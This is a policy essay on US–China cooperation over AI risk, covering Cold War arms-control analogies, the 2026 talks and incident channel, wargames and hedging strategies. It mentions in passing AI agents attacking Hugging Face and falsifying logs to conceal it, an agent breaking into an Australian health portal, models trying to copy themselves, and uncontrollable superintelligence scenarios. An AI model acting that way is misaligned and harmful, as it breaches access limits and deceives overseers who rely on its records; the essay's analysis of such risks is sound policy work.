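Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, and proposals for a hotline also came before the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis added political will, but other shocks did not have this effect. The Baruch Plan failed within 18 months of Hiroshima, and the Berlin crisis of 1961 brought no comparable agreement. SALT I, by contrast, did not follow any single emergency. Scenarios in which an accident leads quickly to a treaty leave out the years of drafting that made a quick agreement possible in 1963.

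*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival learns how to defeat it. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions, so the countries make no deal even if both would gain from one. Satellites solved this problem for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, because they could count missile silos without revealing how the missiles worked. The two countries agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites.

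### Where the comparison with AI breaks

Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. An inspector with enough access to tell might also see the secrets that Coe and Vaynman describe. A count of AI models would also go out of date faster than a count of missiles, because a model can be copied onto a disk.

AI also changes much faster than missiles did. The SALT I negotiations took 30 months. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months, it grows over 30 months by a factor of

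2^(30/7) ≈ 20,

and if it doubles every four months, by a factor of about 180. Negotiators who began by defining a dangerous model would have to revise the definition several times before they signed anything.

Nuclear weapons also have no commercial use. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that arms control is hardest for technologies whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart and which are deeply integrated into the economy. AI is an extreme example of both. A limit on it would restrict hospitals and software companies as well as armies, and inspections would expose much more than a weapons programme. Private companies also own most AI systems, so a president cannot simply order a halt as he could order a missile crew to stand down.

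AI might be easier to agree about than nuclear weapons in one respect. A country that is behind in AI has to fear the leader's intentions, as it would have in the nuclear race, but also the leader's mistakes, because a system that escapes control in California could do damage in Shanghai. China therefore has a reason to want safer American models even if it expects never to catch up.

### The talks so far

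The table places each step on the ladder of cooperation. The lags come from different methods, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Date | Step | Place on the ladder | Estimated Chinese lag | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration | Shared vocabulary | More than 7 months | GPT-4, and a British invitation |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva for the first government talks on AI | Contacts between officials | About 14 months | A promise by Biden and Xi in November 2023 |
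| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear weapons | Matching policies, with no checks | About 7 months on average over 2023–25 | Biden's last meeting with Xi as president |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a government dialogue | Contacts between officials | 5–8 months | Claude Mythos Preview, and a state visit |
| September 2026 | Both announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Incident warning, not yet defined | 3–6 months, for open models | The attack on Hugging Face, and a state visit |
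| Early November 2026 | Bessent says he expects an exchange of testing practices | Exchange of testing methods, still only expected | 6–7 months | Preparations for Shenzhen |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi reach an understanding on human control of military action, according to Bessent | Matching policies, with no checks | 6–7 months | The Shenzhen meeting |
| 20 November 2026 | Trump announces "joint guardrails" | Unclear | 6–7 months | The Shenzhen meeting |

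The Geneva talks took place when the American lead over China was about the longest Epoch AI has recorded. They ended without a joint statement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. Nothing in the talks suggests that the longer lead gave Washington more influence, though one day of talks is a poor test.

In May 2026, the US and Chinese governments described the same agreement differently. Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry said the presidents would launch an intergovernmental dialogue, and spoke of promoting both AI's development and its governance. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Four months later, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced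 nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything on AI.

The September texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are much closer. The White House said on 25 September that the two countries had established a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and had agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council used almost the same words a day later. The main difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use the new term.

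This difference could matter because an official who takes "super intelligence" in its usual sense might think that the American text excludes every existing system. Neither text defines "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

### The understanding that nobody wrote down

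The November agreement on military AI is known mainly from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement. The declaration that the two presidents signed with Putin does not mention AI.

Bessent also described the agreement in at least two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second version is far weaker, because a general could approve an operation in the morning and let AI choose every target for the rest of the day. Centrum.cz's *O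 životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. The two accounts are compatible, but China has not publicly confirmed the commitment Bessent described.

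Even the weaker version would go further than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also be harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He worries that commanders under pressure will accept whatever the machine recommends. A human would then formally approve the decision without really making it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

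Trump went further on the same day as Bessent's interview, announcing that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of superintelligence. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that, the day before the announcement, Trump had dismissed global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Trump may see no contradiction, since he could oppose rules made by many countries and still accept a deal between two.

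### Why the talks moved in 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed to little in 2025 and to several things in 2026. A short American lead is one possible explanation, and Berkowitz reads the September agreement as an acknowledgement that China is a serious competitor. But on most estimates the lead stayed between about four and eight months for much of 2025 and 2026, so it cannot easily explain the change.

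Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the short US lead holds back cooperation because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He also thinks September's modest results may be near the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. His argument partly fits China's position on nuclear weapons, since a country that expects to be stronger later has good reason to delay accepting limits. It also suggests that a longer lead would help only if Beijing stopped believing it could close the gap, but in RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" that loss of hope leads to war.

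Some people close to the talks think that being ahead made Washington more willing to talk. Bessent said in May he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. These statements are the best support in the record for Anthropic's view that leading in AI makes engagement easier.

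But a month before Bessent credited the US lead for the talks, he had put it at only three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. If he is right about both, a lead far shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants was enough to start talks. Both men were also explaining why Washington was willing to talk, and neither claimed that the lead had won concessions from Beijing.

New capabilities and accidents explain the timing of the talks better than a change in the lead does. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release for fear that hackers would exploit it. By the Beijing summit, Bessent was talking to the largest American banks about fixing their software and to China about keeping such models from non-state actors. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September the two governments agreed to a channel for incidents. In both cases the governments discussed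 what had just frightened them, and a change in the lead would not explain that choice of subject.

None of this amounted to a Cuban missile crisis. The agents attacked an American company, and an OpenAI agent later got into an Australian government health portal, but neither event set Washington against Beijing. The fright was milder than in 1962, and the agreements have been weaker too. (A channel between two capitals would not have warned Australia either.)

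The third explanation is a thaw in trade. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Xi seemed to want to extend the trade truce, buy time, and forestall new tariffs and export controls. If so, AI talks are partly a way for Beijing to stay on good terms with Washington. The way the talks are organized supports this view. Bessent runs the American side and has met Vice-Premier He Lifeng to set up the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Before the September summit, the two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

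Relations improved unevenly, however. Shortly before the May summit, the United States sanctioned Chinese satellite and oil companies, and the White House accused Chinese groups in a memo of copying American AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented chips. The talks still went ahead. Trump and Xi had agreed on a trade truce in October 2025 without agreeing on any joint step on AI safety. Mythos and the rogue agents came after that meeting and before the meetings that produced such steps.

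The frights therefore seem the most likely reason that AI safety got onto the agenda, while the truce gave the presidents meetings at which they could act on it. The evidence is thin, because the same two presidents took all the steps of 2026 within a few months. Trump had also returned to office only in January 2025, so part of the earlier gap may reflect a new administration deciding what it wanted.

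Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) is more optimistic about the Beijing summit. It says the meeting moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and calls the long-term prospects promising. On the American side, Chan thinks a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Making an incident channel work

The closest Cold War model for the new channel is the nuclear accidents agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in 1971, when they were near parity, rather than the more famous hotline. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel does not yet define which incidents to report, and the experts VOA interviewed differ on what should count.

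Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test if it took place in either country, even if nobody was hurt, but it might not meet Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but forces companies to admit more failures to a rival.

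Triolo adds that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports. Without those reports, a government may not know about an accident it should warn others about. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and would send anything affecting nuclear command systems straight to the two leaders.

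Speed alone will not settle whether an attack was deliberate. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing ordered an intrusion. A message denying it changes nothing, because a guilty government would send the same message. Now suppose Beijing also supplies technical records that an innocent government could produce 90 percent of the time, and a guilty one could fake 10 percent of the time. The chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

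(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 3 percent.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the channel needs evidence that is hard to fake. AI makes such evidence harder to get. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, so an honest government might unknowingly pass on false records. The records might also reveal how a company's unreleased model works, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

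The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries start by agreeing on shared terms for AI risks, without sharing any technology. This would require little of either side and would work about as well if the leader were two years ahead as if it were two months ahead, because definitions do not help the follower catch up. It would also supply the shared terms that the September texts lack.

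The two sides could still disagree over which terms to use. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the Shenzhen talks, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model. If it did, Washington could use a safety channel to complain about distillation, and Beijing would probably respond with complaints about chip controls. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Limiting the vocabulary to accidents and misuse would help keep safety separate from these disputes.

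### What rivals can safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* covers the harder problem of joint technical work. It assesses each area by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It identifies verification methods and shared protocols as the most suitable of the areas it considers.

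Verification is a good candidate for joint work because neither country gains much by keeping its methods secret. Neither would trust a device for checking data centres that only the other understood. American and Soviet scientists did similar work together in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of estimating their size. This helped to bring a treaty limiting underground tests into force in 1990, 16 years after the two countries had signed it. Joint work on AI verification carries some risk, since anyone who knows how a check works can look for ways around it, and checks built into chips might reveal details of the chips. Researchers can reduce the second risk by working on hardware that neither country uses for its best models.

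Shared protocols are agreed procedures, such as what a laboratory does when a model tries to copy itself or how soon it tells the government. They can describe what people should do without describing how a model works. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would partly fall into this category. A rule that developers test for cyber abilities before release is safe to share, but the test itself may not be, because tasks that measure skill at breaking into networks can also help someone train a model to do it.

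Shared infrastructure, such as common software for testing models, is riskier because each country could plant a flaw in something the other relies on. Open code that both can inspect reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Joint evaluations of dangerous abilities are even harder, particularly when they concern biological or nuclear weapons.

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s over electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. In December 1962, when the United States was far ahead, the Pentagon official John McNaughton described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something like it. He could explain the purpose of the locks without revealing their design. Safer Soviet weapons were good for Americans too, and the United States could share the idea without getting anything in return.

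Alignment research can be hard to sort into what is safe to share and what is not. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to armies and hospitals alike. Results about how models deceive their supervisors are probably safer to share, at least when they help people notice the deception and do not explain how to train a model to deceive better. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a simpler step, in which the two countries discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

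## How governments use the scenarios

A government's domestic AI policy depends on which future it expects, and the United States and China both treat leadership as a realistic goal in their official strategies. Planners can use scenarios to test these expectations and decide what to do if they prove wrong.

### Leadership in official strategies

The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. In it, the administration tells agencies to promote American AI worldwide and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. China Focus thinks the renaming of "safety" institutions shows the same change of purpose, because "safety" suggests a danger that countries share and "security" an advantage over a rival. (This fits the British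 AI Security Institute better than its American counterpart, whose new name contains neither word.)

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the Center for American Progress reports. His argument works only against a pause longer than the American lead, which he estimates at three to six months. The United States could pause for two months and still be ahead, even if China did not slow down.

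An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, compares the American approach to the races for the atomic bomb and space. It argues that AI has no single threshold that brings a decisive advantage, and that the economic gains go to whoever spreads the technology fastest. It also puts the gap between the two countries at two or three months, shorter than most of the broader tests of 2026 suggest.

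In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In *Red Kraken*, CSIS says that Xi more recently gave a speech casting Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, and it interprets this as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. That interpretation is rather strong, since a country can lead in writing rules or supplying cheap models without having the best model.

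Canada has come closer than either of them to publishing scenarios in which another country leads. In March 2025 its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, describes five futures for 2030, which differ in how capable AI becomes, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier:

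- **AI Stall:** AI is hardly more capable than today, but easier to control.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is much more capable but falls short of AGI, and society depends on it too heavily.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more actors have superintelligence that they can control, and could fight a war at machine speed.
- **Hyperpower:** one actor has controllable superintelligence and could impose a global tyranny.
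- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control the superintelligence that somebody has built.

CIGI does not say which country would become the hyperpower. Canada does not lead in frontier AI, so it can discuss this future without admitting that its own strategy might fail. If the AI powers are unwilling to cooperate now, the workshop report advises countries like Canada to lay the groundwork for agreements that those powers could join later. It also suggests protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that an attack on a data centre would not set off a larger war.

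CIGI published the report, and it does not necessarily represent the views of the participants' organisations, so the scenarios are not official Canadian ones. An American or Chinese equivalent would attract far more attention. Rivals could read it as a sign of doubt, and domestic critics could use it to argue that the government was preparing for defeat. Officials may therefore prefer to plan this way in secret, or in exercises that someone else runs.

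### How assumption-based planning works

A planner can examine the possible loss of a lead without writing a whole scenario first. RAND developed a method for this, assumption-based planning, for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps, which start from a plan that already exists:

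1. List the plan's assumptions, meaning everything it takes for granted about the future.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they were false) and vulnerable (something plausible could make them false within the planning period).
3. Set signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
4. Choose shaping actions to make an assumption more likely to hold, or to bring about its failure if that would be welcome.
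5. Choose hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

If an old car might break down on the way to an important dinner, repairing it is a shaping action, and asking to borrow the neighbour's car is a hedging action. Hedging is harder because planners have to imagine that the assumption has failed and make a new plan.

Unstated assumptions are often the most dangerous. Dewar recalls in a later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, that in 1987 RAND researchers found one in a proposed American military doctrine, which took for granted that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The military revised the doctrine to say explicitly how important that lead was. The researchers had shown only that the doctrine depended on the lead, without predicting that the United States would lose it, and the United States did stay ahead.

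Signposts need to be clear and hard to fake, and an appointment can be as good a signpost as a number. Dewar and colleagues give an example from the oil company Shell, which was considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high, and they might collapse if better relations with Moscow led Western Europe to buy more Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore identified people who might lead a Soviet opening, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

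It is hard to prove that the method works. Dewar and colleagues say that doing so would require following a competing plan alongside the first one. They judge it by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because people can find a method useful without making better decisions.

### Testing a plan for a 12-month lead

In May 2026, Anthropic recommended, in short, that the United States keep a 12-month lead and negotiate from it. If Washington adopted this plan, it would first have to create that lead, because the lead measured in 2026 is well short of 12 months.

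The table lists the assumptions that carry the plan. The judgements about vulnerability are the author's.

| Assumption | Why the plan depends on it | How vulnerable it is |
|---|---|---|
| The United States can get 12 months ahead and stay there | Otherwise it has no such lead to negotiate from | Very; the lead is shorter now |
| China cannot copy or steal the best models | Copying shortens the lead | Very; distillation already does this |
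| A lead gives bargaining power | Otherwise Beijing has no reason to offer more | Fairly |
| Beijing will bargain rather than wait or attack | A negotiation needs both sides | Fairly |
| Washington will offer a deal once it is ahead | A comfortable leader may see no need for one | Fairly, and easy to overlook |
| American developers can control their own models | A serious accident could come from the leader | Unknown |

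Matan Chorev, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, doubts the assumption about bargaining power. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, he says major powers will find it harder than they hoped to turn an AI advantage into geopolitical dominance, because they still depend on other countries for resources and markets. He also expects emerging powers to fall further behind the two leaders. If he is right, a long lead might give the United States more influence over Brazil or Indonesia than over China.

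Four signposts would show fairly early whether the plan was failing.

- **The lag on a fixed set of tests.** The plan is in trouble if, at the end of 2027, CAISI's tests still put the best Chinese model less than nine months behind. One result is not enough. On Epoch AI's index, the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 alone spans almost nine months of progress. Several models and at least two sets of tests should agree.
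- **The ratio of American to Chinese compute.** By the rough formula fitted to IFP's figures, the present 16 to one is enough for a 12-month lead only if distillation stops completely. If distillation continues as now, the United States would need about 52 to one. If the ratio fell below 13 to one, even perfect action against distillation would not produce the lead.
- **A confirmed theft of a leading model's weights.** A single case would be enough to reopen the plan. Companies would have to report thefts to the government, and they have commercial reasons not to.
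- **Written offers.** If two rounds of the new US–China dialogue pass without a Chinese proposal on any limit, Beijing is probably not ready to bargain. If they pass without Washington naming a control it would relax, the American side isn't ready either.

The lag is the easiest of the four to misread, because a Chinese laboratory could keep its best model secret and an American company that wants subsidies could exaggerate China's progress. The signposts also have to match the danger. CNAS (2026) divides the race into four phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both possessing it, but warns that the phases may blur if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives. "China has AGI" would therefore be a poor signpost, while a specific ability, such as completing a month-long research project unaided, would be easier to check.

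Washington could shape events by enforcing chip controls, guarding model weights more carefully and offering Beijing a deal worth accepting. These actions can conflict. Chip controls support the assumption that the United States can get 12 months ahead, but they may weaken the assumption that Beijing will bargain. The method ties every action to a particular assumption, so planners can see this conflict before they commit.

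To find hedges, planners would imagine that China had caught up and ask what they would then wish they had done. They might want a tested channel for communicating about incidents, allies who had already agreed on a response, hospitals and power companies that could withstand AI-assisted attacks, and officials who knew their Chinese counterparts. All of these require money or political effort, even if the lead holds.

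### How players behave in exercises

Exercises test how people react when an assumption fails, which a list of assumptions can't do. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, reports that RAND ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, based on nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. The centre responsible has since run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, and RAND funds the work from its own income and from gifts. Players usually take the roles of the president's most senior advisers, in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser.

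Players in Two Moonshots faced a Chinese crash programme and an American company's claim to have reached AGI. Some wanted to accelerate AI development, while others wanted to seek an entente with China. Their positions depended heavily on whether they believed AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. Predd and colleagues report that those who did were more willing to risk instability between the two countries, and that their proposals would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players also often proposed more investment and looser energy regulation, and considered giving AI companies access to classified data.

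The government might base its most dangerous decisions on a claim it could not check. The American company in the exercise had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted government support. Players therefore wanted officials to be able to assess quickly whether AGI had arrived and whether the advantage of being first would last.

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, players lead governments and companies, typically in four teams. The game's developers found that the companies usually end up racing each other, and that they emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Governments that believe they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, and the developers have become more concerned about this over time. These results fit RAND's "Mushroom Cloud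 Computing" scenario, in which a losing government considers war, better than they fit the hope that a losing government will accept the leader's terms.

AI race games can end in cooperation. In one game, the player in charge of China made large secret investments from the start and gained a powerful advantage in cyber operations. The American team spent six game years negotiating an international agreement, and all the major players eventually agreed to stop most research that would make AI more capable. The early version of the agreement had gaps, and a player can give up a research programme more easily than a real government can. Still, the game shows how a deal might emerge even when one side has an important advantage.

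RAND designed another game, Breakwater, to study when a country would attack a rival's AI industry, how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents the results of early sessions as initial observations and hypotheses. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a related game that covers a longer period. Players in Tsunami act as national leaders who have to bring AGI into their economies and armed forces while relations with other countries change.

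In several other exercises the players' main problem was a lack of information. Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times with different participants, opens with a huge cyberattack that the US government struggles to trace. In RAND's seven Societal Warfare games, China exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, and the campaign ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND reports that players had trouble telling protest from foreign interference in time to respond. The players also concluded that Chinese messages succeeded because recipients already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. RAND therefore recommends credible safety commitments from AI companies as a matter of national security, so even a government that cares only about competition has a reason to want them.

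*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on AI companies. Governments in the exercises had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share. International negotiations were too slow to help during the simulated crisis, and they may also be too slow for a government that starts drafting an agreement only after a real accident.

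### What an exercise can prove

Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". A single exercise can show that a certain decision is possible, that officials lack the authority or information they would need (such as whom to call in Beijing), or that two informed people disagree because of a belief neither had stated.

Exercises are much less useful for estimating how often something would happen. Two Moonshots had six runs. If all six groups had recommended acceleration, which they did not, the share *s* of similar groups that would choose otherwise could still be as high as the value that solves

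(1 − *s*)⁶ = 0.05, or *s* ≈ 39 percent,

at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Even this assumes that the players are a random sample of the people who would make the decision, which they are not. More participants help, and RAND's Viral Uplift exercises, about an accidental pandemic from an AI-designed virus, had 119 across ten sessions, according to RAND. But players who argue in the same room influence one another, so those ten sessions do not amount to 119 independent opinions.

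The designers also settle much of the scenario in advance. In Two Moonshots, they decide that China will launch its programme, so the players' choices are no evidence of whether Beijing would do so. American exercises are particularly weak at simulating the other side's reactions. When CSIS ran one for members of two House committees on 21 July 2026, a bipartisan group played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It is probably a realistic attacker and useful for testing defences, but that training makes it a poor guide to whether Beijing would accept a compromise.

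Exercises could still produce better evidence about the main disagreement over leads. RAND or another organisation could run two versions of one scenario that differ only in the size of the lead, say three months and 18 months, and randomly assign groups to them. If 30 percent of groups would propose talks in one version and 60 percent in the other, the organisation would need about 42 sessions of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. RAND's first 52 sessions covered nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six sessions each, but a centre that has run hundreds of simulations could run 84 sessions of one scenario. The results would describe the choices of players rather than presidents, but they would isolate the effect of the lead's size.

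### Strategies that do not depend on who leads

Some planners prefer strategies that would still make sense if the lead disappeared. Frelinger and Mueller propose one called AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, which may change quickly. Their goal is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and leave future leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

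The two researchers draw on what made the Cold War's nuclear rivalry more stable. Once both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines, neither could expect to win by striking first. For AI, the rough equivalent would be chip supplies, data centres and public services that keep working after an attack. China would then gain less by attacking them, and American leaders would have less reason to panic at news of a Chinese breakthrough.

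In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast with the two researchers, Frelinger points out that countries are reacting to expectations about the future, which makes their behaviour unpredictable and misunderstandings more likely. Mueller says most of their argument applies to any advanced AI, whether or not it is a single general system. A strategy that depended on a precise definition of AGI would be much harder to apply.

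However, Beijing might see American countermeasures as preparation for an attack and respond by building more weapons. The strategy also deals more directly with conflict between states than with AI that nobody can control. Resilient power grids and hospitals would help against both, but they would not make an American model do what its developers intended. Anyone who considers loss of control the greater danger will object that the strategy does not limit the pace of development.

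Brian Jackson, also of RAND, makes a similar argument to people who do want to win. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he argues that resilience and risk management belong at the centre of a competitive national strategy. A country that pulls ahead and then suffers a disaster may not stay ahead for long. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six types of American strategy and look for "no-regret" steps that could form the initial foundations of a comprehensive one. Mazarr's own proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, so it requires more of China than the Rideout strategy does.

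RAND's contingency frameworks apply the same kind of hedging to cooperation. According to Society Speaks' summary, *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), they assume that keeping open the option of working with China serves American interests, and they propose five lines of effort for doing so. Washington would have to prepare well enough to use an opportunity if one came, but it would not have to trust Beijing or expect talks to succeed.

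A government can prepare for cooperation by drafting proposals while keeping its chip controls. This does not require relying on China, which opponents worry could undermine America's competitive advantages. The greater risk is probably that officials will write frameworks for a friendlier time that never comes, instead of acting. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) recommends building on existing dialogues and describes the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons as a possible foundation for discussing restraint in other areas.

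### Four policies in four futures

The table gives the author's ratings of four policies by whether they would reduce the danger of an AI disaster or a war between the United States and China. The ratings are judgements, not the results of a model or an exercise, and they do not count keeping the American lead as a benefit in itself. "Domestic safety rules" means American rules on how companies test, secure and release their most capable models.

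| Policy | United States far ahead | Near parity | China ahead | Development halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Mixed: they buy time for safety but deepen Chinese fears | Mixed: they buy time but strain talks | Weak: they did not prevent a Chinese lead | Mixed: tracking chips helps inspectors, but one-sided limits cause distrust |
| Incident channel | Good: an American accident could harm China | Good: either side could mistake an accident for an attack | Good: Washington would need China's warnings more | Good: each side could explain suspicious activity |
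| Shared testing methods | Good: the leader has less to fear from leaks | Mixed: a leak could decide who is ahead | Mixed: China would have less reason to share | Good: both need tests to define what is banned |
| Domestic safety rules | Good: the most dangerous models are American | Mixed: they cost time that a rival may not lose | Good: they stop American companies from cutting corners to catch up | Good: Washington needs them to enforce the halt |

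The incident channel is the only policy rated good in every future, but its benefits are modest and depend on the officials at each end. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the support of two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. The leadership of US agencies also changes greatly with each new administration. A channel that depends on Bessent's relationship with his Chinese counterpart may end when either man leaves office.

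Domestic safety rules do well in three of the four futures. One of these is a Chinese lead, even though the rules would slow the United States when it was already behind. This is because a capable follower that neglects safety can be more dangerous than the leader in the model by Stafford and colleagues, and the follower in this future would be American. The rules do worse at near parity, where binding only one country could let a less careful competitor take the lead. A short testing period would slow developers less than a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the rating would improve if China adopted similar rules.

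The value of shared testing methods depends on what the two countries share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips. If the two countries exchanged only procedures, the rating at near parity would rise from mixed to good.

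Chip controls have the weakest ratings overall, although some of them are debatable. Someone who expects China to be a careless leader would rate the controls higher in the future where China leads, because they would still slow China down. If the aim were to keep the United States ahead, chip controls would rate much higher and domestic safety rules would rate lower. The incident channel's ratings would stay roughly the same, because it slows neither country.
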